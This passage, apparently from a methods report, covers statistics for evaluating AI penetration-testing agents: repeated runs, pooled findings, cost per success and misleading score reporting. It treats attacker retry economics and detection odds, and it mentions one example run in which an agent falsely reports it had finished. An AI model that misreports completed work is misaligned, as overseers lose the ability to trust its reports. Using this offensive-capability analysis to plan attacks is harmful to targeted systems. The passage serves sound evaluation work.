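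Heelan reports that eight runs found the flaw, 66 concluded that there was no flaw, and "the remaining 28 reports" were false. These numbers add up to 102, not 100, so some runs may have produced more than one report, or one of the counts may be slightly wrong. Either way, there were about three and a half false reports for each true one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

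Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, again 100 times, and it found the known flaw only once. But one of the other reports described a similar, previously unknown flaw, CVE-2025-37899. With a 1% success rate, ten runs would have missed the known flaw about 90% of the time, so someone who stopped after ten would probably have decided that the model couldn't find it.

Heelan puts the ratio of useful to useless reports in this second experiment at about 1 to 50, and argues in a reply to a reader that 99% nonsense doesn't matter if there is a way to filter it out. This is true if the filter is automatic. If an expert filters the reports at the rates in the earlier cost example ($100 an hour and 15 minutes per report), checking 50 false reports costs $1,250.

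People can also miss useful findings in the reports. Some of o3's reports on the first flaw included a warning that the obvious repair was insufficient, which Heelan had overlooked when proposing a repair. Heelan noticed this only afterwards, and doubts that anyone would read every report carefully enough to spot it among so many false ones.

### Pooling the findings of several runs

Most penetration tests aim to find as many real flaws as possible rather than capture a single flag, so the useful result of three runs is the combined list of findings. Conde and colleagues recommend scoring both this list and the average run. Their method merges the findings from all the runs, uses a language model to match them to a list of known flaws, and credits each flaw once. It then calculates precision (the share of reported findings that are real) and recall (the share of known flaws that the agent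 found).

One experiment used three deliberately vulnerable web applications with 108 known flaws between them. Two open-source penetration-testing systems, Strix and PentAGI, each ran with four models, and Claude Code ran with one. Every combination of system and model tested every application three times, with a clean installation each time and no memory of earlier runs. No combination found all the known flaws in a single run.

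Pooling affected Strix and PentAGI very differently, although both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Strix nearly doubled its recall and stayed fairly precise. PentAGI's precision fell so much that its pooled score, on a measure that favors precision, was below the average of its single runs.

Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2* suggests why. Ethiack, a security firm that sells its own testing agent, employs most of the people who wrote the paper. In the paper's example, 75% of PentAGI's real findings appeared in all three runs, while Strix's runs overlapped much less. If an agent keeps finding the same flaws, another run adds few real findings but can still add new false ones. The following figures are invented for an application with 60 flaws. They assume that each real flaw turns up in either all three runs or only one, and that every false finding is different.

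| | Repetitive agent | Varied agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings per run | 20, of which 18 recur | 14, of which 7 recur |
| False findings per run | 10 | 1 |
| Pooled real findings | 24 | 28 |
| Pooled false findings | 30 | 3 |
| Precision, one run → pooled | 67% → 44% | 93% → 90% |
| Recall, one run → pooled | 33% → 40% | 23% → 47% |

The repetitive agent finds more flaws in one run, but the varied agent finds more over three runs and produces far fewer false alarms. Pooling runs is worthwhile because their results vary, though the same variation makes any single run hard to predict. As Ethiack points out, a perfectly repeatable agent would gain nothing from a second run.

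The method may exaggerate the harm from false findings in two ways. Its list of known flaws may be incomplete, and a real flaw missing from it counts as false until an expert reviews it. The method also detects duplicates by matching findings to known flaws, so a false finding that appears in three runs apparently counts three times. A person reading the reports would quickly reject the second and third copies.

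The paper and the blog post also describe the effect on rankings differently. Conde and colleagues write that pooling doesn't substantially change the order of the systems, while Ethiack mentions changes in some cases. The blog post includes Ethiack's own agent and the paper doesn't, but the two statements are compatible if only a few systems with similar scores swapped places. With three runs per combination, small changes in rank mean little.

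Longer runs can also accumulate false findings. When Claude Code tested one of the applications, false findings built up quickly in the second half of the runs, and in one run the number of real findings had started to level off by then. Logging the time of each finding would let a firm see when to stop. Conde and colleagues also propose testing agents that remember earlier runs but have not yet done so. Memory might stop an agent from repeating itself, but it would also make the runs dependent on one another, so the formula at the start of this section would no longer apply.

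### One success or every time

Pass@k is the relevant measure for anyone who can retry freely and recognise a success, such as an attacker with many possible targets or a researcher searching for flaws in a copy of some software. The thousand runs that led Carlini and colleagues to the OpenBSD flaw were worthwhile even though nearly all of them missed it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that assessments of what agents could do for attackers should allow for repeated attempts and other uses of extra computing power.

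Having many targets also avoids the diminishing returns described above. Using the SWE-bench Lite data, *More Bang for the Buck* calculates that solving 15% of the faults takes 9,576 attempts if the agent stays with each fault until it succeeds, but only 293 if it moves on after each attempt and drops the faults it has solved. An attacker who doesn't care which target is compromised can likewise avoid the hard ones, so a low average success rate is a poor measure of the danger to the easiest targets.

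The opposite view is that an agent is dangerous or useful only if it works nearly every time. This fits an attacker with one well-guarded target, where a failed attempt may raise the alarm. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, each failure leads to detection with probability d, and detection ends the attack. The chance of succeeding before detection is:

p / [p + (1 − p)d]

The value of retries depends on how often the defender detects failures as well as on the agent's success rate. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and failures are never detected, an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed. If detection ends the run and one failure in ten is detected, the chance of eventual success drops to 53%. It drops to 18% if half of failures are detected, and to 10%, the same as for a single attempt, if all are.

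Some evidence suggests that agents are easy to notice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a March 2026 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by the models of that time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presented a set of realistic test networks in June, reports that agents varied greatly from run to run and left warning signs when defences were active, and describes them as far from reliable attackers.

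GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, so this judgement about reliability is already out of date for the best models. But no security team was watching the range, so the runs don't show whether the model could have avoided detection. RAND argues that evaluations should include active defenders, which would let evaluators estimate d instead of guessing it.

Defenders need reliability because they run the same checks repeatedly. If failures are independent, an agent that completes a nightly security check 95% of the time has only a 21% chance of completing it every night for a 30-day month. Allowing up to three attempts a night raises that chance to 99.6%, provided the harness can recognise a failed attempt.

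Repeated attempts work for a check with a clear end point, such as confirming that a known weakness is still closed. They don't work for finding every flaw in a system, because no verifier can confirm that the list is complete. The defender has to repair all the serious flaws, because an attacker may need only one that the defender's runs missed.

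## Reporting repeated runs honestly

A success rate means little unless the report states how many attempts it is based on. Each claim in the middle column below would mislead readers, even though it could be true of the ten-run example from the first section.

| Practice | Claim | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several runs shown as a single-run score | The agent solves the task | Only four of ten runs solved it |
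| Fastest run shown as typical | It takes 20 minutes | The other successes took 35 to 90 minutes |
| Cost of successes only | Successful runs cost $4 on average | The evaluator spent $14.50 per success |
| Failed runs dropped | Four of eight runs succeeded | Run 9 was a real failure, not a fault in the test |
| Cap left unstated | The success rate is 40% | Four runs were still going at $10 and 120 minutes |
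| Stopping when the result looks good | Four of four runs succeeded | None of the next six did |
| Unequal numbers of attempts | The agent solved the task and a rival did not | The rival had one attempt, which an equally good agent would fail 60% of the time |

### Picking the best result

Two agents with the same best score can score very differently in other runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested models on office tasks in business software, with three runs each. On an expense-claim task, Claude Opus and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen scored 0.10 in another run.

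The open-source project pwnkit, which builds a penetration-testing agent, describes a mistake of this kind in *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026). One combination of features solved a hard challenge in 8 turns, and the project wrote this up as a promising sign. The next day, the same combination failed on the same challenge with the same model. The project concludes that a single solve is an anecdote and that evaluators should publish the success rate per attempt.

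Choosing the best of several configurations has a similar effect. Suppose ten configurations are equally good, with a true success rate of 40%, and each attempts 20 equally hard tasks once. The best of the ten will score about 57% on average, purely by luck. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* discloses this selection by labelling its results "best-harness success rates". Those rates may still be too high unless the evaluator tests the winning harness again on new runs.

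Evaluators can also raise a score by rerunning only the failures, because the total can't fall if the successes aren't rerun. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The agent succeeded on 56 in the first round and 52 in the second, with 63 reproduced in at least one round and 45 in both. Further attempts at the remaining failures brought the total to 64. The paper reports all these stages, but a reader who saw only the 64% would overestimate the success rate of a single run by about 10 percentage points.

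The same selection happens with time, as when news coverage led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy. It also happens when a report counts finished runs instead of successful ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted work in all its runs but, according to an outside check, solved the task in only 44% of them.

### Changing the denominator or the stopping point

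pwnkit's post also shows how much a score depends on which tasks count. The XBOW benchmark has 104 web-security CTF challenges, but 39 of them no longer started in April 2026, mostly because they relied on software packages that had moved to an archive. pwnkit's agent solved 45 challenges. That is 43.3% of all 104, or 69.2% of the 65 that started. On a repaired version of the benchmark, the agent solved 91 of 104, or 87.5%.

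The first two percentages come from the same run with different denominators, although the post treats all three as results for three versions of the benchmark. The third comes from the repaired challenges, but it also combines 74 runs with various settings, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the repairs.

Stopping an experiment at a convenient moment is harder to detect because the published counts look normal. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good agents, tests for a difference five times during the experiment at the usual 5% level, and stops at the first significant result. The evaluator will find a false difference about 14% of the time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) recommends a method from clinical trials that sets a stricter threshold for each check. With five equally spaced checks, the classic version requires a p-value below about 0.016 each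 time, which keeps the overall risk of a false difference at 5%.

### A baseline with one attempt

In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 30 of the XBOW challenges. They built three designs on GPT-5: a single agent, the same agent with a second model that reviews its actions, and a version that also has a planner. They compared these with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5. All four solved 19 of the 30 challenges.

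The comparison was unequal. Each of the three designs had three attempts at every challenge and got credit if any attempt succeeded, while Claude Code had one attempt. The paper also gives the number of successful runs for each design, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50% | 63% | 40% | $1.80 |
| With reviewer | 56% | 63% | 47% | $1.15 |
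| With reviewer and planner | 59% | 63% | 53% | $1.00 |
| Claude Code | 63% | Not measured | Not measured | $1.99 |

When only single runs are compared, Claude Code comes first instead of tying. Its lead could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for 19 of 30 is 46–78%. But further attempts could only have added to its 19, so the paper's conclusion that general-purpose agents are strong baselines is well supported. Its conclusion that all the agents reach the same ceiling is weaker, because one attempt per challenge doesn't show the most that Claude Code can solve.

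A reader with only the headline figures would calculate the single agent's cost per success as $0.90 / 63% = $1.42, which is too low because it divides the cost of one run by the success rate over three runs.

Bouchari and colleagues disclose the difference in attempts, but not in the abstract, where most readers would look. They label the successes as a maximum in the results table, give the number of runs in its caption, and explain in a footnote that usage limits allowed only about three Claude Code runs a day. At that rate, two more rounds would have taken 20 days but cost only about $76. Using pass@1 in the abstract would have made the comparison fair without more runs.

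The paper also states a cap of 50 steps per run. Claude Code averaged 45.5 steps, so if the cap applied to it too, most of its runs must have ended close to the limit. In that case, some of its 11 failures might have been successes with more steps.

### Eleven runs per flag

pwnkit's *Cost per Flag* (2026) argues that security benchmarks should publish costs as well as success rates, and gives the project's own results with GPT-5.4. The agent solved 93 of 95 XBOW challenges, or 97.9%, at $0.48 per run and $5.20 per flag. The total cost was $483.75.

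These numbers don't fit the post's description of the result as "single-shot". One run at each of 95 challenges would have cost about $45, or $0.49 per flag. Dividing the total cost by the unrounded cost per run, $0.478, gives about 1,012 runs, or 11 per flag. The post mentions three retries per challenge, but four attempts at each of 95 challenges would make only 380 runs. The most likely explanation is that pwnkit's software pools all the stored results for a model, as the post describes, and counts a challenge as solved if any run solved it.

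The 97.9% is therefore a cumulative score from about 11 runs per challenge. pwnkit's *Competitive Landscape* (2026) nevertheless calls it a single-shot solve rate and "not a best-of-N aggregate". The same page says that the published 97.1% score of a rival agent, BoxPwnr, combines about ten configurations and five attempts per challenge, and that BoxPwnr's best single model scored 81.7%. Comparing that 81.7% with pwnkit's cumulative 97.9% would be unfair to BoxPwnr.

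Based on the published totals, the success rate of a single pwnkit run could be anywhere from 9%, if the agent solved each of the 93 challenges exactly once, to close to 100%, if it solved them nearly every time.

The cost figure, by contrast, may make the agent look too expensive. The $5.20 is the cost per distinct challenge solved, so repeated solves of the same challenge don't lower it. If half of the runs succeeded, the cost per success as defined earlier would be about $0.96.

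pwnkit deserves credit for publishing the total cost, the cost per run, the model and the token prices, since the mismatch would otherwise be invisible. Its own standards would also have caught the problem. The cost post says that anyone who publishes a best-of-N cost must disclose N, and the leaderboard post lists seven questions for vendors. These include whether a score is single-shot, what the success rate per attempt is, and whether any challenges are missing from the denominator. The 93 of 95 leaves out nine of the benchmark's 104 challenges. pwnkit could probably calculate the single-run rate from its stored results without paying for another run.

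### What security studies usually report

Many published studies give too little information for this kind of check. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers from 2023 to May 2025, which described 18 prototypes for attacking systems with language models. The average number of runs was 4.6 and the median was 5. The survey's text gives a range of one to six runs, but its table includes a study with ten, and the average is 4.6 only if that study is counted. The table gives no number of runs for four of the prototypes.

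Only half of the prototypes had a stated cap on steps or time. The time caps ranged from 10 minutes to 48 hours, so success rates from different studies are hardly comparable. Ten of the 18 evaluations reported costs in dollars, and about half of those also gave token counts.

Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs, each with a limit of at least 32 steps. They base this on averages in the papers they reviewed, not on a calculation of how many runs are needed to support a conclusion. Five runs are much better than one but still leave the success rate uncertain. Two successes in five runs give a 95% interval of 12–77% for that rate, and an agent that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all five runs 59% of the time.

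Later work shows some improvement. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that single runs give unreliable estimates, but that repetition is expensive and benchmarks rarely combine it with an objective measure of task difficulty. *PentestChain* (2026) sets out a protocol with at least ten runs per configuration, confidence intervals, and pass@k for one, three and five attempts. TrustedSec's *benchmarking self hosted llms for offensive security* describes 100 attempts by each of six models at each of eight challenges, 4,800 runs in all. TrustedSec chose 100 because, in ten runs, success rates of 10% and 30% differ by only two successes.

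### A rule for outages and crashes

Evaluators should decide how to treat outages and crashes before the first run, because afterwards they will know which choice gives the better score. For example, in the early result in pwnkit's *Benchmark*, the agent solved seven of ten XBOW challenges, and provider timeouts ended the attempts at two others. One success came from a retry with a 25-turn limit, after the agent had failed with a 15-turn limit. The score could range from 60% (six of ten) to 88% (seven of eight), depending on how an evaluator treats the timeouts and the retry. pwnkit reported 70% and explained both issues.

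A good rule for excluding runs drops a run only if something unrelated to the agent stopped it and the logs contain proof, such as an error code from the provider. It applies to successful runs as well as failed ones. It also states whether excluded runs get replacements, and how many.

When a target crashes during a security test, the agent may have caused the crash. Happe and Cito give the example of EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that often fails and can crash the machine it attacks. Excluding every run with a crashed target would therefore remove some of the agent's own failures. Restarting the target during a run, as TrustedSec's harness does, can also change the result, so the log should record each restart. A run that reaches a cap should also be kept and counted as a failure under that cap, and the report should give the number of such runs.

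The report should then give the results both with and without the excluded runs. The software project specsmith (2026) did most of this when a provider stopped serving one of its two models partway through a coding test, mainly because the account had run out of credit. It listed 182 requested runs, 74 valid ones and 108 provider errors. The model passed 36 times, which is 49% of the valid runs but 20% of those requested. The project was right to withhold its ranking of the two models, because the valid runs may have covered easier or harder tasks than the missing ones.

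The logs should remain available after publication, including those of excluded runs. Erdem could correct the false finding about refusals only because the original error messages still existed.

### A minimum report

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Runs | How many the evaluator planned, started and completed, for each agent |
| Successes | The number for each task, next to the number of runs |
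| Single-run success | pass@1 with a 95% interval |
| Repeated-run success | pass@k and pass^k, with the value of k |
| Cost | Total, median and range for all runs, and cost per success |
| Time | Median and range for all runs, and how many ran in parallel |
| Tokens and prices | Tokens of each type, and the date of the price list |
| Caps | Every limit, and how many runs reached it |
| Versions | Model, harness and target |
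| Exclusions | The rule, when the evaluator set it, and the results with and without the excluded runs |

Most of this information fits on one page, and Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.4* comes fairly close to providing it. This public results page for a test that involves finding backdoors in compiled programs lists 99 runs on 33 tasks, a pass rate of 38%, a total cost of $60.80 and an average duration of 6 minutes, followed by the pass rate, cost and time for each task. The totals work out to about $1.60 per success.

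For a benchmark with several tasks, the interval for pass@1 should reflect the differences between tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends resampling whole tasks. The evaluator draws tasks at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original benchmark, and keeps all the runs of each drawn task. The evaluator then calculates the average success rate, repeats the process perhaps a thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. On the coding benchmark in that paper, pooling all runs misstated the uncertainty by roughly a factor of two.

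When agents report lists of flaws instead of capturing a flag, the report also needs the pooled results described earlier. For comparisons with few runs, Conde and colleagues recommend reporting Cohen's d, which measures the size of a difference relative to the variation between runs. In their experiment, PentAGI scored 12 points higher than Strix on a combined measure of precision and recall when both used Claude Sonnet. The p-value was 0.058, just short of significance, but d was 2.2, which is very large. A reader who saw only the p-value might have wrongly concluded that the systems were equally good. But with three runs each, d is also very uncertain, so the result justifies more tests but doesn't establish that PentAGI is better.

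Here is how a company might describe the ten-run example in an advertisement:

> Our agent captured the flag in just 20 minutes. Successful runs cost an average of only $4.

Both sentences are true. An honest version, with invented details for the tokens, dates and versions, is longer:

> We planned and started ten runs of one task, one at a time, and reset the target before each. Nine ran to completion, and a provider outage ended the tenth after 5 minutes. The agent captured the flag in four of the nine completed runs (44%, 95% interval 19–73%), or four of ten if the outage counts as a failure (40%, 17–69%). From the nine completed runs, we estimate a pass@3 of 88% and a pass^3 of 5%. Four of the five failed runs reached our cap of $10 and 120 minutes, and in the fifth the agent wrongly reported that it had finished. The ten runs cost $58 in total, or $14.50 per success, at list prices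 on 1 December 2026. The median run cost $5.50 (range $1–10) and took 65 minutes (range 5–120). The runs used 98 million tokens, including 96 million read from the cache. We used model version 3.1, harness version 2.4 and target version 1.0. We decided before the first run to exclude outages and not to replace excluded runs. All ten logs are public.

### When repetition costs too much

Repeated runs are often affordable for short CTF tasks. At pwnkit's $0.48 per run, ten runs of all 104 XBOW challenges would cost about $500. Expense, the usual objection to repeated runs, is a much stronger objection for cyber ranges and long penetration tests, where a single run can cost hundreds of dollars. Evaluators have three main ways to save money, and each loses some information.

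The simplest option is to run fewer tasks more often. This suits an evaluator who wants to know which tasks an agent solves reliably, which single runs can't show, but it makes the result less representative. Suppose an evaluator has time and money for 100 runs, and the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier simulation. Running 100 tasks once each estimates the average success rate on similar tasks with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The standard error rises to 7.6 points with 20 tasks run five times each, and to 10 points with ten tasks run ten times each.

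*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* found that on its coding benchmark, even unlimited repetition would narrow the intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the typical model. It therefore suggests a pilot of two or three runs per task to check whether more are worthwhile. Repetition may help more when testing security agents, because their long runs leave more room for variation.

A second option is to run a smaller set of tasks that gives nearly the same results as the full set. Conde and colleagues set a budget, for example 40% of the cost of the full benchmark, and use past results to find the subset within that budget whose scores correlate best with the full scores. This is useful for frequent checks during development. However, a subset that worked well for past agents may not suit a new one with different strengths, so they advise periodically running the full benchmark and checking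 the subset again. A subset may also leave out a target that tests something unusual. For example, one of their three targets was especially good at exposing false findings, and the largest was better for measuring how many flaws an agent misses.

The third option is to stop testing once the results are precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a free UK AISI tool that does this and works with Inspect. After each batch of results, the tool calculates an interval for the success rate and stops when the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator chose. It can stop individual items early as well as the whole benchmark. In nine trials on question-answering and writing benchmarks, with about 2,000 planned tests each, the tool would have skipped 57% to 97% of the tests. The final scores would have differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

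The tool stops based on the width of the interval, not on whether the score is favorable, which is very different from stopping when a result looks good. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times its actual width, so it runs longer and rare successes have more time to appear. None of the nine trials had a success rate that low, so Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

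The savings will probably be smaller for security agents. The trials had around 200 items each and required an interval 5 points wide. For a single cyber range that an agent completes half the time, reaching that width would take about 1,900 runs, and even an interval 30 points wide would take about 50. The tool can also stop when further runs barely narrow the interval, but the result may still be imprecise.

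Adaptive stopping also leaves tasks with different numbers of runs, so an evaluator can't estimate pass^10 in the standard way for a task that stopped after four runs. The tasks must run in random order, or an early group of easy ones could end the test too soon. Ordinary confidence intervals can become unreliable when the evaluator checks them repeatedly to decide when to stop. *CELEUS* (2026) uses "anytime-valid" intervals, which remain correct whenever the evaluator stops, though they are usually wider for the same number of runs.

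An evaluator who can run the agent only once can still publish a success as one success in one attempt. This result shows that the agent can do the task, but not how often it succeeds, because the Wilson interval is 21–100%.
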